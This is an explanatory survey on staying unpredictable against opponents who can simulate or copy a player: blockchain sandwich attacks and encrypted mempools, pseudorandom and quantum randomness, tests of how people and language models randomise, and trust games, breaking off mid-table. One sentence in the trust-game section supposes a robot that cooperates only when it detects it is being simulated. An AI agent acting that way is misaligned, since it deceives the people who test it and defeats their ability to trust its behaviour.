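Every day, blockchain traders have to hide a move until a deadline. On many blockchains, a new transaction waits in a public queue, called a mempool, until a block producer orders it among other transactions and adds it to the ledger. Bots watch the queue, simulate what each transaction will do, and try to get their own transactions in first. Sun and colleagues point out that block producers can do the same, and can simulate other people's transactions as often as they like. This is pure-strategy simulation, because a pending transaction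 reveals exactly what its sender is about to do.

In a sandwich attack, a bot sees an order to buy a token and buys some first, which raises the price. The victim then pays the higher price and pushes it up further, and the bot sells at a profit.

Most existing protections hide orders from the public but don't encrypt them, so somebody can still read them. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) searched six blockchains for sandwich attacks on supposedly protected transactions between July 2023 and June 2026. Solana had 28 million of them, far more than Tron (38,567), Ethereum (30,607) or Base (1,889). The attackers made over $346 million after fees, nearly all of it on Solana. The search found no persistent attackers on the other two blockchains, Arbitrum and Monad.

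The protections failed in different ways. On Ethereum, many victims had used services that show orders to selected traders, who are supposed to trade only after the victim. Some services disclosed the full order. Others hid details or mixed in decoys, but a bot could pick out the real orders by comparing two services' feeds. Heimbach and colleagues could not prove which feeds the attackers used. They also found that bots attacked 2,875 private transactions after the network discarded the blocks that had made them public.

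Tron processes transactions in order of arrival, so bots raced to get theirs to the block producer first. On Base, some victims traded so predictably that the bots didn't need to see their orders, so hiding the transactions would not have helped these victims.

### Encrypted queues

An encrypted mempool keeps the contents of transactions secret until the network has fixed their order. In *EIP-8184*, Elowsson, Florentine and Ma (2026) proposed one for Ethereum called LUCID. According to *Hegota Headliner*, a proposal to include LUCID in an Ethereum upgrade, the sender could reveal the transaction or leave that to a trusted party or a group that shares the key.

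A sender who holds the key can refuse to reveal the message. A trader could submit a sealed order, watch how the price moves, and reveal the order only if it has become profitable. *A Criticism of LUCID and Encryption-Scheme-Agnostic Encrypted Mempool Designs* calls this the biggest weakness of the design and predicts that any encrypted mempool will have it until better cryptographic tools exist.

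A group that shares the key can open every transaction on time, but enough of its members could also collude to read transactions early. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) examines this risk in Shutter, an existing system whose key holders derive a new key for each short period from a long-lived one. Leaking one period's key exposes only that period. But a coalition that can produce a period's key early also holds enough of the long-lived key to read everything until the group replaces the long-lived key.

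Aptos, another blockchain, introduced optional encrypted transactions in October 2026. Radar Digital's *Aptos activates Encrypted Mempool on mainnet* (2026) reports that using them doubles the minimum price per unit of computation and adds a fixed charge of 375 units. The sender's address and fees stay visible. Brooks's *Aptos launches encrypted mempool to curb MEV on mainnet* (2026) adds that the system causes delays and raises security concerns.

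In *h is for hardness*, some Ethereum developers opposed making LUCID a main feature of the planned Hegotá upgrade, partly because of leaks like these. They also thought the design was too new and noted that few blockchains had used encrypted mempools at scale.

Encryption hides orders from useful traders as well as harmful ones. Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *SoK*, finds that all current proposals also suppress same-block auctions that return some of the trading profit to users. *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay* (2026) describes attacks that don't depend on seeing a victim's order. Encryption can make these more profitable because it also hides the attacker's trades, so nobody can respond until the network decrypts them.

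## What can a player use as randomness if the opponent can simulate it?

If the opponent has an exact copy of the player's program and memory, the player needs random bits that are generated after the copy was made and that the opponent cannot read before making its own move. These can come from a new secret seed or a physical random number generator. The player can also base its choice on a long calculation, but this works only if the opponent has to reply before it can finish the same calculation. A program that predicts its own choice and does the opposite will not fool an opponent that can predict the program better than the program predicts itself.

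### Copied programs

An opponent who has copied the internal state of a player's pseudorandom generator can run the generator forward and predict the player's future moves. A better generator or a longer seed doesn't help, because the opponent doesn't have to search for the seed.

The copy must include the generator's position in its sequence as well as its seed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes saving and restoring a test environment for AI agents in which software tools fail at random. The snapshots initially left out the generator's position. With the right seed but the wrong position, restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. Once the snapshots included the position, all 24 matched.

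An opponent that knows the seed but not the player's position in the sequence can soon find it by generating the first million moves and looking for the place where they match the player's last 40. The chance of a match in the wrong place is about one in a million.

Copying can also defeat a generator by accident. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) discusses cloud services that save time by starting many copies of one virtual machine. The copies can then produce the same "random" encryption keys. Giving each copy's operating system fresh randomness is not enough, because many programs keep their own generators, which continue from the copied state. One remedy the paper proposes is to erase that state when the machine is suspended, so the program must draw a new seed when it restarts.

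### Fresh physical bits

A player can protect itself in the same way, by drawing a secret 128-bit seed after the opponent has made the copy. The opponent then has to search for the seed again. Against an opponent with unlimited computing power, the player needs a fresh random bit for every round of matching pennies.

The opponent's copy can draw fresh bits too, but they will be unrelated to the player's. Running the copy many times therefore reveals only the probability of each move, which Kovařík and colleagues call mixed-strategy simulation. An opponent who can make another copy between rounds will also get any bits the player has stored, so a player who expects this should draw new bits just before each move.

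Physical generators get their bits from noise. A thermal generator measures the small voltage fluctuations that heat causes in a circuit. *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (Kulikov, Storz and colleagues, 2024) points out that an opponent could in principle predict a classical process like this by examining it at the microscopic level. A quantum generator measures something that has no definite value beforehand, such as when a radioactive atom decays. *New quantum device generates randomness using quantum vacuum fluctuations* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a rack-mounted device that produces 4.1 billion bits per second, enough for a million rounds of matching pennies in a quarter of a millisecond.

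Real devices have flaws, but a small bias does little harm in matching pennies. Kulikov and colleagues used commercial quantum generators whose excess predictability is below 0.00001, according to the manufacturer. An opponent who fully exploited that would gain at most 0.00002 points per round, or about 20 points in a million rounds, while luck alone typically shifts the total by about 1,000.

A player can remove a larger bias if it stays constant. In John von Neumann's method, the player flips the coin twice, counts heads-tails as heads and tails-heads as tails, and starts again if the two flips match. Both orders are equally likely, however biased the coin is.

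The method can increase the bias if the opponent influences the coin between flips. Suppose the opponent can give either side a 51% chance on each flip. By favoring heads on the first flip and tails on the second, it makes the final result heads 52% of the time. No fixed processing rule can turn every imperfect source of this kind into nearly fair bits.

Leakage does more damage than bias. Kulikov and colleagues give the example of a book of numbers from an excellent generator. The numbers may contain no pattern, but they are useless for encryption because anyone with the book can look them up. Similarly, an opponent who can read the player's memory after the draw wins every round, even if the bit came from a perfect quantum source.

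Tampering is hard to detect from the output. A dishonest manufacturer could put a pseudorandom generator in the box and keep a copy of the seed. The output would pass the usual statistical tests, but the manufacturer could predict every bit.

A Bell test can rule this out. Kulikov and colleagues placed two superconducting circuits 30 meters apart. In each trial, each side received a random bit as a question and had to return a bit as its answer before light from the other side could arrive. If the questions were random and a hidden list had fixed the answers in advance, a standard measure of agreement between the answers could not exceed 2 on average. The experiment measured 2.271. After adjusting for slightly predictable questions, the researchers could conclude that the answers contained new randomness.

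The researchers ran 1.34 billion trials in about nine hours and extracted 20,431,465 private, nearly perfect random bits. The result holds even if the circuits are malicious, provided nobody could guess any question bit with more than 50.75% probability. They still had to trust the equipment that supplied the questions and recorded the answers.

### Costly computation

A program without random bits could let a long calculation choose its move. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes two reasons for being unsure what a known program will print. Its input might come from an unseen coin toss, or its output might depend on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which one hasn't calculated. More thinking can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty.

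A digit of π can work like a coin toss for someone who can't compute it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent choosing between a guaranteed 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. If the agent can't predict such digits better than chance, the digit is worth ½ on average and the agent should take the 0.6. A stronger agent that could compute the digit would choose the better option every time.

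A weaker player therefore can't hide its move this way. If the calculation takes the player an hour, an opponent who is 100 times as fast finishes it in 36 seconds.

The player can do better if it doesn't have to finish the calculation before the opponent replies. It announces that its move is heads if the result of a certain calculation is even and tails if it is odd, and gives the opponent 60 seconds to answer. Both then work out the result. As with a time-lock puzzle, this is safe only if the opponent's fastest machine needs more than 60 seconds to do the calculation.

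The opponent must also be unable to start early. If the player's program always uses the same calculation, an opponent with a copy can do it in advance. Letting the opponent choose the input doesn't help, because it can try inputs beforehand and pick one whose result it knows. The input has to be something that neither player could predict or control, such as that day's closing prices on a stock exchange. The randomness then comes from a public event, and the calculation keeps the opponent from using it before the deadline.

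The computation needed for prediction can also discourage an opponent from attempting it. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) describes a game between a server and a receiver in which randomizing well and predicting well both require computation that lowers the player's payoff. Under reasonable assumptions, the game has an equilibrium in which the server randomizes only weakly and the receiver uses only a weak predictor. In matching pennies with a stake of 1, perfect prediction raises the opponent's average payoff from 0 to 1, so it is worthwhile only if the computation lowers that payoff by less than 1 per round. An opponent with a copy of a fast program can easily stay below that limit.

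### Self-prediction

Another proposal is for the program to estimate the probability that it will play heads, then play heads if the estimate is below ½ and tails otherwise. Playing the side it considers less likely pushes the frequency of heads toward ½.

Playing heads and tails equally often doesn't make a player's moves hard to predict. Suppose a program plays heads when heads make up less than half of its past moves and tails otherwise, with the share starting at zero. It plays heads, tails, tails, heads, and then alternates between tails and heads forever. The share of heads approaches one half, but an opponent who notices the pattern wins every round after that.

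A better estimator, such as a logical inductor, would also detect the pattern. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own behavior, and revises them so that no efficient betting strategy with limited losses can make unlimited profits. If a program that bases its estimates on a logical inductor began to alternate, the estimates would come to reflect the alternation, and the program would then break the pattern.

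*Logical Induction* proves that in a self-referential case like this, the estimates approach one half. If they were below 0.49 in infinitely many rounds, the program would play heads in all of those rounds. A bettor who paid less than 49 cents each time for a ticket worth $1 if the program played heads would gain more than 51 cents per round, and the total profit would grow without limit. Estimates above 0.51 in infinitely many rounds would give a similar profit to someone betting on tails. The definition of a logical inductor rules out unlimited profits of either kind.

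The same argument works for other probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) illustrates it with a brain scanner that checks whether a person's confidence is below 80%. If the person has to judge whether their own confidence will be below 80%, it ends up so close to 80% that they can't tell which side the scanner will find it on.

The actual moves are less regular than the estimates. The share of heads repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to one half but need not stay there. The program could play heads for a very long stretch before balancing it with tails. Its opponents are still limited, because no efficient bettor can keep profiting from the estimates.

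A stronger opponent with a copy of the program still wins, because the program is deterministic. The opponent can run the copy, including the part that estimates the program's own behavior, and read the move. The program can't predict its own move with certainty and then do the opposite, since the prediction would be wrong. The opponent doesn't have this problem because its prediction isn't an input to the program.

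*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* analyzes repeated matching pennies between a logical inductor and a much stronger one. The weaker player wins when the picks differ and also gets a small payoff if both play heads. The stronger player can simulate which action the weaker one will judge best, but it cannot predict the weaker one's exploration steps, which are occasional rounds where the weaker player tries an action just to learn what happens.

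Suppose a win is worth 1, a match on heads 0.01 and a match on tails 0. The weaker player could guarantee itself an average of at least 0.5 per round by flipping a fair coin. Instead, it learns to play heads almost always and gets 0.01, because whenever it judges tails to be better, the opponent plays tails too. Its moves are unpredictable only when it explores, and the share of rounds in which it explores shrinks toward zero, so exploring doesn't improve its average.

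Oesterheld and colleagues describe an even simpler choice. One option pays ½ for certain, and the other pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses the first. An agent that knew which option it would choose would want to switch, which would contradict that knowledge. The agents in their theory learn to take the guaranteed ½.

That works because one action is safe, but matching pennies has no safe action. In the long run, these agents are sure to earn only what some fixed action guarantees, and any fixed action in matching pennies can lose every round. Oesterheld and colleagues chose not to require agents to randomize, partly because randomizing can lower their payoff in some games, such as when a predictor penalizes it.

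### Convincing someone else that bits are random

A player who only wants to hide its own move doesn't have to prove that its bits are random. Aaronson notes in *On the JPMC/Quantinuum certified quantum randomness demo* that a Geiger counter next to some radioactive material is enough to produce quantum random bits. Proof matters when the bits come from somebody else or when several people have to accept them, as in a lottery. A distant provider could send pseudorandom bits instead, and no test of the bits alone would reveal it.

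Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed in 2018 that a quantum computer could provide the proof. The protocol works as follows:

1. The verifier generates a random-looking quantum circuit and sends it to the provider.
2. The provider runs the circuit, measures the result, and returns a string of bits before a short deadline.
3. After many rounds, the verifier uses a classical supercomputer to check whether a sample of the strings fits the circuits.

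The deadline is too short for a classical computer to simulate the circuit accurately. A quantum computer can answer in time, but its measurements are random. Under plausible assumptions, no efficient quantum method can score well while always giving predictable answers. Fast replies that score well are therefore evidence that the strings contain fresh entropy.

The score for n-bit strings is 2ⁿ times the average probability that an ideal quantum computer would have returned them, minus 1. For large random circuits, honest samples from a perfect machine score about 1. For a smaller example, suppose a two-bit circuit should produce its four possible strings with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. On average, random guesses score 0 and honest samples score 0.46, but a cheat who always returned the likeliest string would score 1 without any randomness. The deadline has to be too short for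 the cheat to find that string.

The first experiment used a 56-qubit trapped-ion computer over the internet. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) report that the computer took an average of 2.15 seconds per valid string, within the 2.2-second limit. Simulating one circuit exactly would take about 100 seconds on Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer. The team collected 30,010 valid strings and checked 1,522 of them. The score was 0.32, just above the required 0.3. This certified 71,313 bits of entropy, or about one bit per second.

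The figure assumes an adversary with a perfect quantum computer and four times Frontier's classical computing power. For each circuit, the adversary runs it honestly or simulates it with the best methods known to the researchers. It would have to run at least 1,297 circuits honestly to have more than a one-in-a-million chance of passing, and each of those circuits contributes about 55 bits. An adversary with six times Frontier's power could simulate so many of the circuits that the experiment would certify practically nothing at the same level of confidence. The analysis also doesn't cover all other strategies an adversary might use.

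The provider could also partly control the strings by generating many valid answers and returning one that begins with a particular bit. The verifier therefore shouldn't use the first bit directly as a coin toss. Aaronson explains that this selection removes only a little of the total entropy, so the verifier can still extract nearly uniform bits by processing the strings with a short random seed of its own.

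Liu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) later cut the deadline sharply in *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*. They sent 64-qubit circuits to a newer machine one layer at a time and withheld the measurement instructions until the quantum state was nearly ready. The reply then took 30 milliseconds on average, and the score rose to 0.586. Light travels about 9,000 kilometers in that time, so any cheating computer would have to be within 4,500 kilometers for the signal to travel both ways.

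The provider sees every string it returns, so certified bits are not automatically secret, which matters to a player who wants to hide a move. This experiment addressed the problem with a newer protocol, in which the client combines the quantum bits with imperfect private bits of its own. If the client's source has enough hidden entropy, the result is nearly perfectly random and stays private even if the quantum bits are public. Against an adversary with five times the power of the Aurora supercomputer, the source needs at least 0.41 bits of entropy per private bit. The limits on the adversary have to hold only during the experiment, so a faster computer built later would not reveal the output.

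*Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) argues that certification can't be trusted if it relies on quantum supremacy claims extrapolated from small circuits to large ones. It also warns that an adversary could pass off classical simulations as quantum results. The objection to extrapolation applies less to the trapped-ion experiments, because the researchers checked a sample of the large circuits. Passing off simulations remains a concern, since someone may have a faster way to simulate the circuits.

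Two players who only need a single fair toss can use Manuel Blum's telephone protocol instead. In a discussion under Aaronson's post, Pradeep Niroula, one of the experimenters, said the quantum protocol's advantage is that it turns a short random string into a much longer one. But checking the strings takes about as much computation as faking them, so Aaronson expects most people to use simpler sources in the near future. A weaker player would probably have to let someone with a supercomputer do the checking, and trust them too.

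## How well do people and language models randomise in practice?

Most people and language models are predictable when they try to randomise without help. A player can choose the wrong probabilities, fail to carry out the right ones, or leave a random source unused. Experiments with language models show that a random number generator reliably fixes only the second of these problems.

### People

In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson describes an informal demonstration in which a simple program, written for a class at Berkeley, used patterns in people's earlier keystrokes to predict whether they would type "f" or "d" next. It was right about 70% of the time, and Aaronson couldn't beat it either. In matching pennies, an opponent who guessed the player's moves with 70% accuracy would win 0.4 points per round on average.

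*Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models* (2020) reports a slightly lower average accuracy, about 64%, in predicting people who were told to randomize. At that accuracy, they would lose 0.28 points per round. For a few people, no predictor did better than chance. Some participants played against the predictions and saw their running gains and losses, but this feedback had no clear effect on how well they randomized.

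In another test, students each submitted 1,000 bits typed by hand. *Predicting and generating time series by neural networks* describes how a perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, predicted each bit from the ones before it and adjusted itself after every guess. It predicted the students' bits better than chance. On some sequences it was right only 50% of the time, but the students who submitted those later confessed to using random number generators, digits of π and similar sources.

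When people try to make up random coin flips, they commonly switch between heads and tails too often, which *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* calls the alternation bias. In *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) found the same deviations from randomness when people tried to draw at random from uneven distributions or from ones they had just learned.

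People may be harder to predict over short stretches. For *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), 167 people produced 21,975 strings of imaginary coin flips. The researchers told them they would be paid only if an algorithm could not confidently identify their flips as human. The task was to predict the eighth flip in a string from the first seven. In an earlier study of the same task, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), random guessing gave an average squared error of 0.25, and two models from behavioral economics reduced it by at most 0.0012. If their predictions were well calibrated, the models would pick the right side at most about 53.5% of the time. However, these models apply one general rule, and a program with a long record of one person's choices can learn that person's habits.

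Practice and high stakes may help people randomise. Foster cites studies in which professional tennis players and soccer penalty takers came closer to equilibrium than people in laboratory games.

### Following given probabilities

A language model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, but this does not guarantee that its answers will follow a requested probability. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, using 100 separate requests for each probability. Every model nearly always gave the likelier answer. When asked to answer "1" 49% of the time, for example, the models answered "0" almost every time. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature, a setting that makes output more varied, to its maximum changed almost nothing.

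A year later, Foster found the same problem in six newer models. The instructions gave probabilities from 1% to 99%, and each decision took place in a fresh conversation. When the models reasoned before answering and the two actions had unequal probabilities, four of the six chose the likelier action every time. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely action in 6 of 960 decisions, compared with about 166 if it had followed the instructions. Reasoning increased Qwen3.8's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

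Showing the models their own earlier choices replaced one pattern with another. In sequences of ten decisions at even odds, five of the six models chose each action about half the time, but they switched actions from one decision to the next 80 to 99% of the time, so an opponent could win most rounds by betting on a switch. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action, while a fair coin would do that in only about 12.

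The models often work out the right probabilities. In one of Yang and Zhang's tests, a model had to assign a fragment of genetic code to one of two nearly identical genes. It was told that 1,000 fragments had already matched gene A and 1,500 gene B, so it should choose A 40% of the time to keep the totals accurate. All five models calculated the 40% correctly but almost never chose A.

Language models randomise accurately when they have a random number generator. Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1 and let them decide whether and how to use it. They used it in nearly every decision, and their average errors fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0. Even perfect randomising would produce errors of about 1.3 to 2.5 points in samples of that size.

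### Choosing the probabilities

In a real game, nobody tells the player which probabilities to use. Foster tested this with an uneven version of matching pennies, in which Row wants to match and Column wants to differ. Each cell gives Row's prize, then Column's.

| | Column picks left | Column picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row picks bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

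Despite the $80 prize, Row picks top only half the time in equilibrium, so Column averages $15 whichever side it picks. Column picks left one time in eight, so Row averages $18.75 whether it picks top or bottom. If the $80 prize were $20 or $40 instead, Row would still pick top half the time, and only Column's probabilities would change. Foster tested all three prizes, and also multiplied every prize by 10 and by 100. Each of the three commercial models made 2,160 decisions, and each of the three models with downloadable weights made 8,640.

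The large prize attracted both people and models. In Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt's 2001 experiment with a similar game, 96% of people in Row's position picked top. In the version with the largest prize, Foster's six models picked top in 95 to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned without the tool. A Column player who expected this could always pick right and earn almost $20 per game instead of $15.

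In many of the replies that Foster read, the model calculated the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. Gemma 4 wrote in one reply that it should be flipping a coin but had to pick one action. This does no harm in a single game against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, because Row's two actions then earn the same on average. It becomes a weakness when many people use the same model. Given the same prompt in Row's position, two copies of a model chose the same action at least 83% of the time in every case but one. An opponent can therefore predict how one user's model will play by observing another user's, or by querying the model before the game.

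The way a game is described also matters. Yang and Zhang turned a game much like this one into a story about a startup that must choose between a luxury and an affordable product. The models were far less likely to consider randomizing in this version, and instead tried to guess what the rival would expect.

### Leaving a random source unused

Foster repeated the game with the random number tool available. To measure how exploitable each model was, Foster used half of the model's replies to each prompt to pick the opponent's best action, then calculated what that action earned against the other half. The table gives the opponent's gain as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff. The column on tool use covers only the games with the two larger prizes.

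| Model | Decisions using the tool | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

With the tool, the opponent's gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions when the large prize was $20, but rarely used it when the prize was larger. Nemotron used the tool in most decisions, but as Column in the game with the $80 prize, it picked left 31% of the time, compared with an equilibrium probability of 12.5%.

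An opponent doesn't need much data to exploit these habits. In Foster's test, the opponent chose its action after seeing five replies to each prompt from Haiku, Luna and Gemini, and twenty from the other three models. Foster used only these sample sizes, so fewer replies might also be enough.

Foster recommends telling the model the right probabilities, if they are known, as well as giving it the tool. An earlier paper, *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025), also found that telling the model helps, at least for stronger models. In the game it used, each player had seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each of seven rounds, both players secretly picked an unused horse, and the faster one won a point. Picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Before every move, the software privately offered each model a random pick, so the model only had to decide whether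 to use it.

Five models played ten tournaments against each opponent under each of three sets of instructions. The weaker models mostly ignored the random picks, even when the instructions said that random play was an equilibrium. The stronger models often used them when told this, but less often when the instructions presented the game as a famous Chinese story about winning with a clever plan. Against weaker opponents, the stronger models stopped randomising and exploited their opponents' patterns, which can improve their results but gives up the protection of random play.

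Yang also describes a small trial with a person, who kept losing with plans such as sacrificing slow horses to use up the opponent's fast ones. After several rounds, the person started using prime numbers to pick horses and began to break even.

### Making random choices from text

A language model without a random number generator can randomise better by first writing out a random-looking string. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) prompts the model to generate such a string and then calculate its choice from it. A common method is to add up the characters' numeric codes, divide by the number of options and take the remainder. For example, the codes for "k7Q" are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, which could stand for rock in rock-paper-scissors.

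Adding the codes of many characters can cancel out their biases. Suppose each character's code is even 70% of the time, independently of the others. The sum of ten such codes is even 50.005% of the time, so choosing heads when the sum is even and tails when it is odd is almost as good as flipping a fair coin.

Misaki and Akiba tested five models on tasks with two, three and nine options, collecting ten batches of 100 answers for each task. When asked for 30% heads and 70% tails, DeepSeek-R1 missed by an average of 26.2 percentage points without the string and 4.3 with it. A pseudorandom generator missed by 4.0 points in samples of the same size.

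They also had a model play rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs, in matches of 100 games. The programs had the full history of both sides' moves and searched it for patterns to exploit, while the model had no history. With the string method, the model won about as often as it lost, for an average score close to zero. It scored lower when told to follow the equilibrium but given no string, and it lost consistently when it could choose freely.

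The string method can fail if the model uses too little of the string. QwQ-32B wrote 1,000 strings for coin flips, and 947 of them began with the digit 7. In 50 cases it chose heads or tails from the first character alone. Of those 50 strings, 45 began with 7, and they produced 43 tails and 2 heads. Small models can also get the arithmetic wrong. On a fair coin flip, a model with 1.7 billion parameters was further from even odds with the string method than without it.

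The string doesn't protect a player whose opponent can reproduce the model's output. A model's reply depends on its weights, its prompt and the random draws that its software makes as it picks each word. In one experiment, Misaki and Akiba removed those draws by setting the temperature to zero. The strings still became harder to compress, a sign of greater complexity, as the model reasoned for longer. But an opponent running the same model with the same prompts could in principle reproduce them all. The rock-paper-scissors programs had access only to the moves, so those matches don't test the method against an opponent with a copy of the model.

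### The value of knowing a player's program

The RevengeBench study, in which language models reconstructed hidden programs from their moves, also measured how much a program benefits from secrecy. Rahmani and colleagues had language models write programs to beat fixed opponents. Each model had five rounds to improve its program and saw the results of 30 simulated games after each round. In some contests the model knew only the rules of the game. In others it also had either the opponent's source code or a reconstruction that a model had made by watching the opponent play. Five models competed against 20 programs in four games, for a total of about 81,000 simulated games.

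Every model won more often with the reconstructed code than with the rules alone, and most often with the true code. Rahmani and colleagues chart the win rates without listing them, so the ranking is clearer than the size of each gain. GPT-5, the strongest of the five, performed nearly the same overall in all three conditions. The true code gave it a large advantage in the first round, but this shrank toward zero as GPT-5 learned from the results of its games. The weakest models benefited through all five rounds because they barely improved without the code. Keeping a fixed program secret therefore protected it for only a few rounds against a strong opponent.

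These contests probably overstate the value of reconstructed code, because the researchers chose the programs that models had reconstructed most accurately. The programs were also easy targets in one respect, since they never changed their strategies or tried to conceal them.

Across all 75 programs in the benchmark, a program's strength had almost no correlation with how hard it was to reconstruct. Designing opponents to draw out informative moves improved reconstruction in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but on average it reduced the distance between the reconstructed program's moves and the real one's by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

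### The effect of more computing power

None of these experiments measured how a player's losses change as its opponent gets more computing power, with everything else held constant. Yang matched stronger models against weaker ones, but they differed in more than computing power. Rahmani and colleagues came closer by running the same model, GPT-5.5, at low and high reasoning effort. With more reasoning, the average distance between its reconstructions and the hidden programs fell from 0.12 to 0.08. This shows that extra computation helps an observer work out fixed rules, but not how much it would help against a player who randomises.

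Giving the player more computation had mixed effects. Foster's models became more predictable when they reasoned before choosing. But when Misaki and Akiba had a model use the string method to pick random numbers from 0 to 127, longer reasoning made the numbers more uniform.

Most of the players in this section had weaknesses that an opponent could exploit with very little computing power. The key-press program, the perceptron and Foster's method of learning from past replies could all run on an ordinary computer. A player with such weaknesses needs a better source of random choices even against an equally powerful opponent.

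## When does a player lose by being unpredictable?

A player loses by being unpredictable when the other player can refuse to deal and will go ahead only if they can predict cooperation. Private coin flips protect a player in matching pennies, but in a game of trust they can lead the other player to refuse, which leaves both with nothing.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) proves that in zero-sum games, a player never gains by letting the opponent simulate them, however much payoff the opponent gives up to do so. It also gives a small game in which only the simulated player gains from the simulation. Each cell lists Alice's payoff, then Bob's.

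| | Bob picks left | Bob picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice picks down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Alice does, Bob gets 1 more by picking left than by picking right. Alice knows this, so if she can't see his choice, she picks down, which gives her 2 and him 1. If she can see his choice before she moves, Bob can pick right instead. Her best reply is then up, which gives her 1 and him 2. Bob gains because his choice is visible, and Alice would be better off if she couldn't see it.

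### A trust game

Visibility can also help both players. In a 2024 example from Kovařík and colleagues, Bob's robot asks Alice for a $100,000 loan, which will earn a $40,000 profit. If she trusts the robot, it can cooperate and split the profit, or defect and keep her money.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

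Bob does best to defect if Alice trusts the robot. Without simulation she therefore walks out, and both get nothing.

Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 for pure-strategy simulation, which shows her exactly what the robot will do. If she always paid, the robot would have to cooperate. But then she could save the $2,000 by trusting it blindly, and Bob would be tempted to defect again. The players can settle on probabilities that give neither a reason to change:

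- The robot defects 2% of the time. Blind trust then earns Alice 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 100 = 17.6, and simulating earns her 0.98 × 20 − 2 = 17.6.
- Alice simulates 80% of the time and trusts blindly 20% of the time. Cooperating then earns Bob 20, and defecting earns him 0.2 × 100 = 20.

On average, Alice makes $17,600 and Bob makes $20,000.

Alice wouldn't simulate more often if simulation were cheaper. If it cost $1,000, she would still simulate 80% of the time, because that rate removes Bob's temptation to defect. The robot would defect only 1% of the time, and her average payoff would rise to $18,800. If simulation cost more than about $16,700, she would do better to walk out.

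The players may also fail to reach this outcome. In another equilibrium, the robot defects at least 90% of the time and Alice walks out without simulating.

Kovařík and colleagues proved in 2023 that pure-strategy simulation helps in a class of trust games, apart from some with tied payoffs, when simulating Bob reduces Alice's payoff only slightly. In these games, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if Bob could commit to an action. Simulation lets Bob make something close to a strategic commitment, but Alice has to give up some of her payoff to see it.

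All of this assumes that the robot Alice simulates is the one she later deals with. Bob might give her fake code or change the code afterward. The robot might also cooperate only when it detects a simulation. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to rule out as AI agents grow more capable.

### A coin that Alice cannot predict

Suppose the robot instead contains a random number generator that Alice cannot predict. Simulation now tells her only how often the robot cooperates, which is mixed-strategy simulation. If it cooperates with probability x, trusting it earns her

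20x − 100(1 − x) = 120x − 100

on average. This is positive when x is above 100/120, or about 83%.

Bob can therefore replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates just over 83% of the time. If Alice trusts it, he averages about 33 instead of 20. She would need a cooperation rate of at least 102/120, or 85%, to earn back the $2,000 she spends on simulating the robot. But once she has run the simulation, she can't recover that money by refusing to trust the robot, so she will trust it at any rate above 83%.

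Bob has no reason to offer more than that, so Alice loses almost $2,000 if she simulates, and she stops. If she trusted him blindly, he would send a robot that always defects, so she walks out. Compared with pure-strategy simulation, the private coin costs Bob $20,000 on average and Alice $17,600.

Alice could solve this problem by binding herself beforehand to reject any robot that might defect. She can't do this in the model, where she always makes the best reply to what she finds. Bob can count on her accepting an 83% robot because rejecting it would gain her nothing.

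Kovařík and colleagues extend this negative result to every game in which the simulated player sees the other's action before choosing its own, provided that player never picks a response that is needlessly bad for both. The robot can respond harshly to all but one of Alice's actions, then cut her payoff from the remaining action to what she could have guaranteed herself anyway. She therefore gains nothing to offset the resources the simulation uses.

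### Partial trust

A safer way to do business gives Bob a reason to stop earlier. Suppose Alice can also register her company somewhere with higher taxes but more secure banks, and the robot can't tell whether she has. Alice's payoff again comes first in each cell.

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
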